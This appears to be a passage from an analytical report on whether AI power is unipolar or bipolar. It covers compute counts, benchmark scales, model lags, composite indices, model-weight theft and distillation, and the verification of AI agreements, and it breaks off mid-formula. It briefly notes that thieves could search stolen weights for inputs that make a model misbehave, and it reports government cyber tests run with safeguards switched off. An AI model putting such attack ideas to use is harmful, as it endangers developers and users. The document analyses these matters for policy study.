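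John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) defines a great power as a state that could put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state. A state's share of total capability can't show whether it meets this criterion. By analogy, China would be a pole in AI if it had enough compute for the most important military and economic uses, however much more the United States had. Nobody has established how much compute those uses require. The distribution of compute is therefore unipolar by the numerical thresholds, which measure relative size, but may not be unipolar by a criterion of sufficiency.

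### What counts as a country's compute

All these calculations assume that each chip belongs to one country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many machines are available remotely through cloud services. Ownership is no better a guide to who uses a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates the big companies' holdings, notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models.

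For some countries, counting positions by company headquarters gives a very different result from counting them by territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from materials to services, and records which countries have a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one activity takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position by headquarters and four by territory. Liu and Turobov add that a headquarters or factory in a country does not establish that its government controls the activity.

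Chinese companies rent many of their chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's compute was in foreign data centres, largely in the Malaysian state of Johor. The proportion was a third for compute in clusters big enough to train the most advanced models. If China has 10 percent of the world's compute at home and this is four-fifths of what it uses, it uses 12.5 percent of the world's compute. The extra compute matters a good deal to Chinese labs but does not bring China near either threshold.

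Counting compute by location is the right way to measure what a government could seize or switch off, while counting it by user is the right way to measure what a country's companies can build today. Rented compute can therefore count towards different countries' totals, depending on the question. China might lose access to the chips its companies rent in Johor during a crisis, so a measure of what Beijing could mobilise should discount them heavily.

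### Errors in the compute data

Analysts know much less about China's stock of AI chips than about America's. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The low and high estimates would put the total at about 1.6 million and 2.9 million, or about 9 to 17 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI reports for the world.

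ChinaTalk tried to check such estimates by measuring Chinese compute in two ways. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion article with the same title estimates how much compute China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and training runs need. It arrives at almost the same number, although the two analysts did not compare notes beforehand.

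The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the demand estimate depends heavily on an assumption. It divides a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents by 20 percent, the assumed share of the fleet that is working at any moment. The article gives 10 to 30 percent as a plausible range, which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Some of the increase must be real growth, but some may come from differences in method.

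The unit of measurement also affects a country's measured share. According to Banyan Hill, China has received 18 percent of the world's AI chips since 2022 but less than 10 percent of their total computing power. Computing power is often expressed in H100-equivalents, which usually compare chips by peak operations per second and leave out memory and the speed of connections between chips.

Counting peak operations may in turn overstate China's capacity. Epoch AI built another index that estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the world's stock of AI chips grew 4.6-fold by this index in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but only 2.6-fold by peak operations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the peak capacity and 73 percent of the capacity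 for serving agents.

All other chips thus made up half of peak capacity but only 27 percent of the capacity for agents. A country with 10 percent of the world's peak capacity, all of it in average non-Blackwell chips, would have about 5.4 percent of the capacity for agents. China has access to some Blackwell chips through renting and smuggling, so its true figure is probably higher. In a test with a real model, Nvidia's GB300 chip served only about half as many requests as Epoch AI's index predicted.

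These choices help explain why careful sources differ about the American lead. The lead was 5 to 1 in clusters in May 2025 and 7 to 1 in compute supplied since 2022, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives about 16 to 1 for late 2026. All three ratios are well above 2 to 1, the largest gap at which a second state would count as a pole under Schweller's rule.

Unreliable compute data can still change the measured polarity. A Voronoi (2025) chart lists 39.6 million H100-equivalents for the United States, more than 23 million for the United Arab Emirates and over 7 million for Saudi Arabia. On these numbers, Schweller's rule would make the Emirates a pole and leave out China. But the three totals add up to about four times Stanford HAI's figure for the entire world. The chart also attributes the Emirates' 23 million equivalents to about 188,000 chips, so each chip would have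 to match about 120 H100s. The most likely explanation is that the compute figures include data centres that were only planned.

### Model scores have no true zero

The United States and China look almost equal when judged by the quality of their models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap at 2.7 percent on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

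The percentage has no useful meaning. Arena calculates its scores in much the same way as chess ratings, so that only the difference *d* between two scores matters. It predicts how often the higher-rated model will win:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a difference of 39 points, the probability is about 56 percent. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, this prediction would stay the same, but the percentage gap between the scores would shrink from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would grow to 8.4 percent. The Celsius scale also has an arbitrary zero point, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

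Shares of Arena points mean just as little. The American model has 51 percent of the two models' combined points, so the effective number is 2.0, a perfect bipolar system. But adding the best model from each of eight other countries, all with about 1,400 points, would raise the effective number to almost 10. Even a model that lost nearly every comparison would have a substantial share, because zero points on this scale is nowhere near zero ability. We can convert the difference in points into odds, which do form a ratio. The American model wins 1.25 times for every loss. But these odds reflect voters' preferences, and nobody has shown that they track military or economic strength.

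Arena users mostly ask for things that several models do well, so differences on harder work are difficult to see. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models. The American models took complete control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the leading American models completed 28.5.

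Unlike Arena scores, these results have a true zero, since a model can fail every task, but their ratios still depend on which tasks the testers chose. The American lead was 1.7 to 1 in steps of the network attack, 2.4 to 1 in average scores on the browser tasks, and 20 to 0 for complete control. A test with easier tasks would have shown a smaller gap. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with those models.

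The order was reversed on Arena's coding leaderboard. In July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top it, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, nevertheless finds a large American advantage in coding agents, which carry out whole programming jobs. Arena's voters compare two short programs, whereas companies give coding agents a week's work, so they are testing different abilities.

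Epoch AI's Capabilities Index depends less on any single test, but it has no true zero either. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the end of 2025, the highest American score in the index was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest Chinese score was 145, for Qwen3-Max. Because the zero point is arbitrary, this 9-point gap does not represent a 6 percent difference in capability.

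### Leads in months

Measuring a lead in months avoids the problem that the scale has no true zero. The analyst takes a Chinese model's score, finds the earliest American model that reached it, and counts the months between the two releases. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3. In Epoch AI's data, the American model o3 had passed that score in April, so Qwen3-Max was about five months behind. Numbering the scale differently would not change this result, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

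The method is still sensitive to errors in the scores. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max is about 140 to 153. With a score of 140, the model would have been at least eight months behind, while with a score of 153 it would have been ahead of every American model then available. An average over many models is more reliable than any single comparison, which is a reason to prefer Epoch AI's average lag of seven months to an estimate based on the newest release alone.

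A gap in compute can also be measured in months, which gives a much larger number. If American and Chinese compute both grew 3.3-fold a year, the world's recent rate, China would need about 20 months to reach today's American level from a gap of 7.5 to 1. ChinaTalk uses this measure to estimate how far a new American rule on rented chips would set China back. It expects the gap in models to be narrower than the gap in compute, because a follower can learn from the leader's results, distil its models or steal their weights.

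The Institute for Progress estimates, in an analysis summarised by Heffernan, that an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute would put American models about 13 months ahead if Chinese labs could not distil them. Distillation closes roughly half of that gap, leaving about six and a half months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute advantage would add a little over three months to the lead before distillation. This rule of thumb assumes that every doubling has the same effect.

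No threshold exists for how many months ahead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer. A threshold would have to depend on what the leader could do with the time. A lead in months is therefore only weak evidence about polarity. It shows that China can build what the United States built recently, and the comparison includes no third country.

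### Composite AI indices

Many governments prefer a single ranking that covers all aspects of AI. The best known is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Its 2024 edition combined 42 indicators for 36 countries under eight headings: research and development, responsible AI, the economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. The tool converts each indicator to a common scale and takes an average using weights that users can set.

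The United States scored about 70 and China about 40 in that edition, which used data for 2023. A year later the scores were about 79 and 37. It would be wrong to apply Schweller's rule to these scores, because they average a country's positions on scales whose end points depend on the other countries in the sample, and so don't measure an amount of anything. The rule would classify the world as bipolar based on the first pair of scores and unipolar based on the second.

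The weights in an index can determine who leads it. Heffernan cites figures for private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, which gives the United States 96 percent of the two countries' total. Heffernan also cites China's share of the AI patents granted worldwide, which was about 74 percent. If we assume, generously, that the United States received all the other patents, it would lead an index of only these two indicators when investment had more than about 34 percent of the weight, and China would lead when investment had less. No fact about AI settles whether a dollar of investment matters more than a patent, so the result depends on the weights the index's designer chooses.

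Dividing by population has an even stronger effect. With 75 percent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the United States has about 38 per thousand inhabitants. A country of six million people with 300,000 would rank above it, at 50 per thousand, despite holding less than 2 percent of the world total. Per-capita figures suit studies of how well a country serves its citizens, but a great power's rivals have to contend with its total stock of chips. Anyone who builds a composite index has to make the same choices about indicators, weights and scaling, as the OECD did for the OECD.AI Index it published in February 2026.

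A weighted average also lets one asset make up for the lack of another. Suppose country A scores 100 for electricity and 10 for chips, while country B scores 55 for both. With equal weights, both average 55, although A has too few chips to use most of its electricity for AI. If we multiply the two scores and take the square root, A gets 32 and B still gets 55. This geometric mean suits assets that work only in combination.

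Qian gives reasons to doubt several indicators that make China look strong. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Many of the best AI researchers are Chinese, yet of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs have access to large amounts of domestic data, but they and their American rivals train mostly on the same public web pages, about 1.1 percent of which are in Chinese. Her argument is about progress at the frontier and doesn't cover industrial strength, which is on Waltz's list.

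No weighting can make up for data the index lacks. Stanford's tool relies on public information such as papers, patents and investment, so it misses models that intelligence agencies use in secret and results that labs don't publish. It also has no heading for military use, so two countries could have the same score even if one had put AI into its air defences and the other had only written a strategy for doing so.

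### Which measure for which question

| Measure | Result | Polarity it implies | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC, 2012 | China 0.22, US 0.14, India 0.08 | Bipolar by Schweller's rule, multipolar by Thompson's | Who has the people and heavy industry for a long conventional war? |
| GDP × GDP per head | US ahead of China by 10 to 1 at market prices, 2 to 1 after adjusting for price levels | Unipolar, but only narrowly after the adjustment | Who has the most output left after meeting the needs of its own population? |
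| Compute by location | US 72 to 75 percent, China about 10 | Unipolar by both rules | Which government could seize, tax or switch off the chips? |
| Compute by owner | Five American companies have 71 percent | None, because companies are not states | How many companies would have to agree to a limit on compute? |
| Arena scores | US ahead by 39 points | None, because the scale has no true zero | Whose answers do users prefer? |
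| Cyber tests | US 76 percent, China 32 on the browser tasks | None, because the ratio depends on the tasks | What could each side's best tested model do in an attack? |
| Lead in months | US ahead by seven months on average | Two contenders, but no threshold for a pole | How soon will the follower have what the leader has now? |
| Composite AI index | US first and China second in Stanford's tool | None, because the scores depend on the weights | In which areas is a country's AI sector weak? |

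## Model weights as a structural or unit-level attribute

Chip counts and benchmark scores do not show who holds a copy of which model. Unlike tanks, model weights are files that can be copied, so a rival can acquire a frontier lab's best model while the lab keeps its own copy and perhaps never finds out. It is therefore unclear whether weights are an attribute of individual actors, part of the distribution of capabilities, or a condition that all actors face.

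### How weights differ from a tank or a factory

Copying a model's weights costs far less than training them. RAND's 2024 study of how labs could protect weights cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and a connection of one gigabit a second can carry a terabyte in a little over two hours. A thief who got past a lab's defences could therefore take a model of several terabytes overnight. RAND thinks the size of the file helps defenders, because such a large transfer is easier to notice than the theft of a model's architecture, the design chosen before training, which an engineer can memorise. A thief with physical access would not need to send the weights over a network. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives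 of training data. They planned to train a model there on rented chips and fly home with it.

The owner can still use a model after its weights are stolen, but may lose more than its advantage. The thief can take its time searching the weights for inputs that make the model misbehave, and these would also work on the owner's copy.

Stolen weights are of little use without chips. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things: the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run the model. The chips have to hold the weights in memory while the model runs, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s. That might be enough for a small team of hackers, but a state that wanted to use the model throughout its ministries, factories and armed forces would need far more.

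The early nuclear age offers a partial parallel. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949, largely because it first had to produce the plutonium. Using model weights similarly requires chips, but weights are a finished product rather than a plan, so they work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable machines.

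### Three positions

On one view, model weights are a unit-level attribute, like warheads or any other weapon. This view holds that weights sit on machines a particular actor controls, that an inspector could establish what that actor has without looking at anyone else, and that a model's abilities do not depend on who else has it. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a browser will find it however many copies of the model exist.

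The objection to treating model weights as a unit-level attribute is that it ignores what an owner loses when someone copies its model. If China copied the best American model, the American lab would be unchanged, but the United States would have lost its lead in models. A defender can reply that a tank is also worth less when the neighbours have more tanks, yet it is still an attribute of its owner. That is a sound reason to classify weights as a unit-level attribute, but it does not establish who is stronger.

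If structure includes the distribution of capabilities, as Waltz holds, then the distribution of frontier model weights can be structural. On this view, weights count as a capability if a state can turn them into wealth or security and can keep them from others. Their distribution therefore stops contributing to structure once everyone has them.

The distribution of model weights can count as structural even though it can change overnight. A critic could object that structure should explain patterns that last for decades, but the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and was still an important fact about the distribution of capabilities. A lab can also renew its exclusivity by training a better model before rivals match the old one. For the distribution to matter, the leader has to keep its lead in the newest models long enough to use it.

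The third position is that the ease of copying models is a structural modifier, which limits how long any lead in models can last. Every developer keeps its weights in files that an intruder could copy, and those that sell access to a model show customers its outputs. Ease of copying meets the test for a modifier because, if copying became harder while everyone kept the same models and chips, leaders would be safer and followers worse off, whichever countries they were in.

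The ease of copying model weights can be treated as structural even though some labs have better security and some states have better spies. The general feasibility of copying is distinct from any one actor's skill, just as the general feasibility of hiding missile submarines is distinct from one navy's skill at it. A lab chooses its own security measures, but the available methods of attack and defence determine how much protection those measures can provide.

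Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a technique changes the competition only if it helps labs with little compute much more than labs with a lot. Copying does this, because the leader has no better model to copy. It can let a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. The article considers three ways to compensate for a lack of compute, and only one of them, inventing better algorithms and improving data faster than the leader, offers a chance of overtaking. A lab that has caught up may, however, find it easier to overtake later.

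### Theft by rivals with little and much compute

The effect of stealing a model's weights depends on how many copies the thief can run. Suppose we measure a state's AI work as the number of agents it can run multiplied by how much each agent gets done. Suppose also that an agent running the leader's model gets three times as much done as one running the rival's own model, and that both need the same compute.

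Suppose a rival's own model does a third as much work per unit of compute as the leader's, and the rival steals the leader's model weights. If the rival has 1 percent of the leader's compute, the theft raises its AI work from a third of 1 percent of the leader's to 1 percent. If it has 80 percent of the leader's compute, the theft raises its AI work from 27 percent of the leader's to 80 percent. Schweller's rule requires a pole to have at least half of the leader's capabilities, so the theft creates a second pole in the second case and changes almost nothing in the first.

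China is closer to the weaker of these rivals. With a ninth of American compute, it would go from about 4 percent to 11 percent. Parrack calls the American lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, but he expects the United States to be able to deploy about nine times as much AI even if the models are equal. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. If he had stolen weights, he would not need to train the model, but he would still have only those 16,000 chips to run it on.

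Some uses of a model need very little compute. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the British AI Security Institute, one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network used up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. That many tokens cost about $85 at the advertised prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A small state or a criminal gang with $1 million could make nearly 12,000 such attempts. A weak rival that steals a model's weights can therefore do serious harm even though the theft doesn't change the ranking of the great powers.

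A stolen model also becomes outdated. It comes without the staff, data and chips that will produce its successor, so a thief who cannot train models has to steal again to keep up. But a rival with a lot of compute could use the stolen model for research and continue training it.

The likelihood of such a theft is still a matter of expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and in government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to attacking suppliers. Some had already worked against other digital systems, and others were newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge. The experts then estimated which attacks could be carried out by each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These estimates are rounded averages of opinions, and most experts commented on only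 a minority of the attacks. RAND also described five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker.

At that time RAND knew of one, arguably two, leaks of leading models, involving Meta in 2023 and the French lab Mistral in 2024. Leading models have since become far more dangerous if misused, but they also need more compute. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so an answer of a few hundred words cost well under a cent. Tokens have since become cheaper, but a model that works on its own for hours uses millions of them. A thief's supply of chips therefore matters more than it did in 2024.

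We know less about whether labs' defences have improved. Parrack still relied on RAND's 2024 study when he wrote in October 2026 that frontier labs were not on track to withstand an attack by a state. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) took a leak that April involving Anthropic's model Mythos as a sign that the company's security was inadequate for dangerous capabilities, but a leak from a lab need not involve weights. RAND's findings favour the modifier position because they concern methods that threaten every lab that trains frontier models, but they are too old to show how strong the modifier is today.

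### Publication and the lag of open models

A lab that publishes a model's weights makes the model available to all its rivals. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, argued in *Geopolitical Considerations* that rival countries could then skip the cost of training and spend the money on products or military applications, and that the developer could not see how they used the model. The agency warned that this could undercut chip export controls, though it conceded that nobody knew how much open models would add to rivals' military research.

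The warning about chip controls applies to training more than to use. Each copy of a published model needs chips to run, so a country with ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many copies. Once a frontier model is public, the distribution of chips matters more because having the model is no longer an advantage. This fits the second position, that weights are part of the distribution only while someone can keep them exclusive.

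A developer also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies.

So far, open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples.

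The average lag was four months. The criterion for this figure is lenient, since the closed model could be ahead in 95 percent of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the lag to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese lab Zhipu published in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. On longer attacks through simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's tests of open models from 2025. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. The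 simulated networks had no active defenders.

Other tests show longer lags. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle found Chinese models four to six months behind American ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train for. Private tests may overstate the lag, however. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, warns that private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model can score below its true ability.

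CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind leading American models and that the gap between the US and China was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The same article cites an independent index on which the gap had stayed fairly constant.

All these figures are backward-looking. The usual measure, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is how long ago the frontier had the laggard's present ability. It does not show how long the laggard will need to reach the present frontier, which will take longer if the frontier has just jumped. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made such a jump in cyber skills in April 2026, and AISI said that its results could not predict when open models would follow. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight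 models* reported a lag of six to seven months on cyber tests for GLM-5.3, then the leading open model. This is consistent with a gap that grew after April, but Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

A lag of four to ten months supports, within narrow limits, the claim that exclusivity can be structural. At any moment, a few labs had abilities that nobody could download, and they renewed this advantage by training new models. But the lag is long enough for a cyber operation and too short for most armies to reorganise. It also does not directly measure copying, because other labs trained the open models themselves, partly with their own ideas. Measuring how much copying shortens leads would require an estimate of what followers would have achieved without it.

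### Access that the owner can withdraw

Most users of the best closed models never hold the weights. They send requests to the developer's machines, and the developer can cut off their access. Hindustan Times reported that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest model, and that Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The next day Zhipu announced GLM-5.2. A company in Berlin that relied on Fable 5 lost its service, but a decision in Washington could not disable a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

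Paid access to a model is a relation between a supplier and a customer, which none of the three positions describes well. No weights are transferred when access begins or ends, so an analyst should not count Fable 5 among Germany's capabilities just because German companies pay to use it. The owner could also keep some control over weights it shared if they were held on hardware that enforces conditions of use.

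Withdrawing access also does not undo what a customer has already distilled from the model's replies. CNAS (2026) notes that developers can target particular skills by choosing what to ask. Much distillation is legitimate. Some labs make smaller versions of their own models this way, and some sell distillation tools to business customers.

Distillation lets followers skip the most compute-intensive part of recent progress. The Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American labs now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from those that work. A follower can instead train on the finished solutions. The article cites an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from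 its strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Chinese labs have collected large amounts of material from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three of them had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the legal research institute LawAI. In September Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months.

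The Institute for Progress still has the most specific estimate of the effect, which is that distillation cuts a 13-month American lead to about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the method. The institute compared the compute available to the top labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad, and used the past relation between compute and capability to estimate the lead that the American compute advantage should produce. It then estimated how much distillation shortens that lead, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its model R1.

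80,000 Hours expresses the same estimate in chips, as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many. The arithmetic is consistent, since that would cut a 16-to-1 American advantage to 4 to 1, or from four doublings to two. But the figure restates the institute's result and does not confirm it.

The estimate assumes that the past relation between compute and capability still holds and that results from one lab's experiments apply to copying from a competitor. Both assumptions are uncertain. DeepSeek had full access to its own larger model, while a lab that queries Claude through fake accounts has less access. ChinaTalk calls the evidence useful but scarce. The estimate fits the observed lag of about seven months, but this is an independent check only if the institute did not use that lag to calibrate it.

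Critics question how much distillation matters. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only so far and that Chinese labs have published genuine innovations. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February as very mixed. Transformer says nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation. ChinaTalk estimates the total benefit of following to be somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because followers also pick up published research and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

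New defences could show who is right. Anthropic and OpenAI have started to hide their models' full reasoning and to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a drop of 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers collect. But a 90 percent drop from 180 million messages would still leave 18 million, more than the three labs collected in the campaigns reported in February. A 99 percent drop would leave 1.8 million, over twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Hiding reasoning also protects some skills better than others. A programming agent has to show its customers the code it writes and many of the actions it takes, and a rival can run the code to check that it works.

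If the institute is right and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months. In late November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that the lag might grow to nine months, from between three and six. The United States had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so it would be unclear which measure had caused a longer lag. Anthropic claims that blocking both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it has a commercial interest in such measures.

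The institute's estimate, if roughly right, is the best evidence for the modifier position. It compares the actual lead with what the lead would be if copying were impossible and everyone kept the same chips, as the test for a modifier requires. One of ChinaTalk's arguments also supports this position. If American labs delayed releasing new models by six more months, Chinese labs would have six months less of new material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

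### What the cases decide

| Case | What changes | What stays the same | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a rival with little compute | One more actor holds the weights | The ranking of the great powers | Weights are a unit-level attribute |
| Theft by a rival with much compute | The rival's AI work multiplies | The owner can still use the model | The distribution was structural until the theft |
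| Publication of a frontier model | Nobody can keep the model exclusive | The distribution of chips | Weights are part of structure only while exclusive |
| Access that the owner can withdraw | Customers gain a service and followers gain training data | The owner alone holds the weights | The ease of copying is a structural modifier |

The positions are compatible because they are about different things: the weights file, who has it, and how quickly others can obtain or imitate it. The third is the most useful for judging how long an advantage in models will last. It has much less effect on an advantage in chips, which can't be copied as files.

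Copying also affects how much a lab should invest in a lead. If a rival will match each model within six months, a lab that spends $1 billion on training has about six months to recover the money, or for its government to gain the military benefit. A government that wants a longer lead can pay for better security, restrict access or keep its best models secret. Restricting access or keeping models secret means that fewer people benefit from them, including the country's own citizens.

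### Why secrecy hides the distribution

All the estimates of leads and lags compare models that outsiders can test. American labs often withhold their most capable models for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. Epoch AI also warns that its figures may understate the gap between closed and open models, because its index leaves out models without enough public benchmark results. Chinese labs may withhold models too, though ChinaTalk cites evidence that they tend to release theirs quickly.

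Theft is even harder to observe, because the owner still has the weights afterwards. The thief also has good reasons to stay silent, since announcing the theft would lead the owner to repair its defences and might expose a spy. A stolen model can run in an ordinary data centre that already serves other purposes, whereas nuclear programmes need reactors or enrichment plants, which inspectors and satellites can look for.

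A model's behaviour gives only weak clues to its origin. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. The resemblance could come from distillation, from stolen weights, or from training on web pages that quote American chatbots. An investigator who could compare two sets of weights might be able to tell these causes apart, but a state that had stolen a model would be very unlikely to hand over its copy. If its intelligence service used the model only on its own machines, no published measure of the balance of power would change.

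## Verification capacity as a structural or unit-level attribute

Outsiders cannot see what the chips in a data centre are computing. This helps a government hide a stolen model and makes agreements to limit AI hard to check. If the United States and China both promised to train no model above a certain size, each would need verification capacity to find out whether the other was keeping its promise. It is hard to say whether that capacity belongs to the structure of the system, because the term covers detection, access and verifiability, which are different things.

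### Detection, access and verifiability

Detection is what a state can find out by its own means, such as satellites, spies and intercepted messages. It is a unit-level attribute because one could list a country's satellites and analysts without examining any other country. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that better detection can make an agreement possible. American and Soviet talks on freezing strategic nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, after both sides had developed satellites that could watch missile silos.

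Access is permission to look more closely. The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases. Another country with the same army and satellites as the United States would not have had this permission. Access is therefore a relation between particular states, and Waltz excludes such relations from his definition of structure.

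Verifiability is a property of a technology, defined as the extent to which anyone can check how others use it without exposing an unacceptable amount of secret information. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. This is true whichever navy owns the ships, so verifiability could be a structural modifier.

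Arguments about AI often confuse what a state can observe from outside with what an agreement could verify. Satellites cannot show what a Chinese data centre is computing, but an AI agreement with China might still be verifiable by other means. Satellites could not keep track of intermediate-range missiles either, because crews moved them on trucks at night, yet Washington and Moscow verified a ban on them once they admitted each other's inspectors.

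The opposite mistake is to infer from a promising technology that states will be able to check on each other. A chip that can prove what it has computed helps Washington only if China installs it and lets Americans read the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explicitly assume that governments have the political will to cooperate. Quoting their technical conclusions without this assumption wrongly implies that governments will grant the access that verification requires.

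People can also mistake a lack of access for a property of the technology. When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, the right to inspect under it ended, but the missiles themselves did not become harder to count. *Brokerage in the Black Box* makes a similar mistake when it calls the opacity of AI a durable structural feature. Some of that opacity comes from neural networks themselves, but some exists only because companies and governments deny outsiders access that they could grant.

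### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms are expensive, so two rivals should both gain from an agreement to buy fewer of them. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors see more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain the rarity, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

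In their model, one state could arm and another monitors it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*, and if it succeeds, everyone finds out. The arming state gains *G* from new weapons but loses a reward *R*, which the other state pays for compliance, once its cheating comes to light. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the state complies when

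[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *R* ≥ *λG* − *k*

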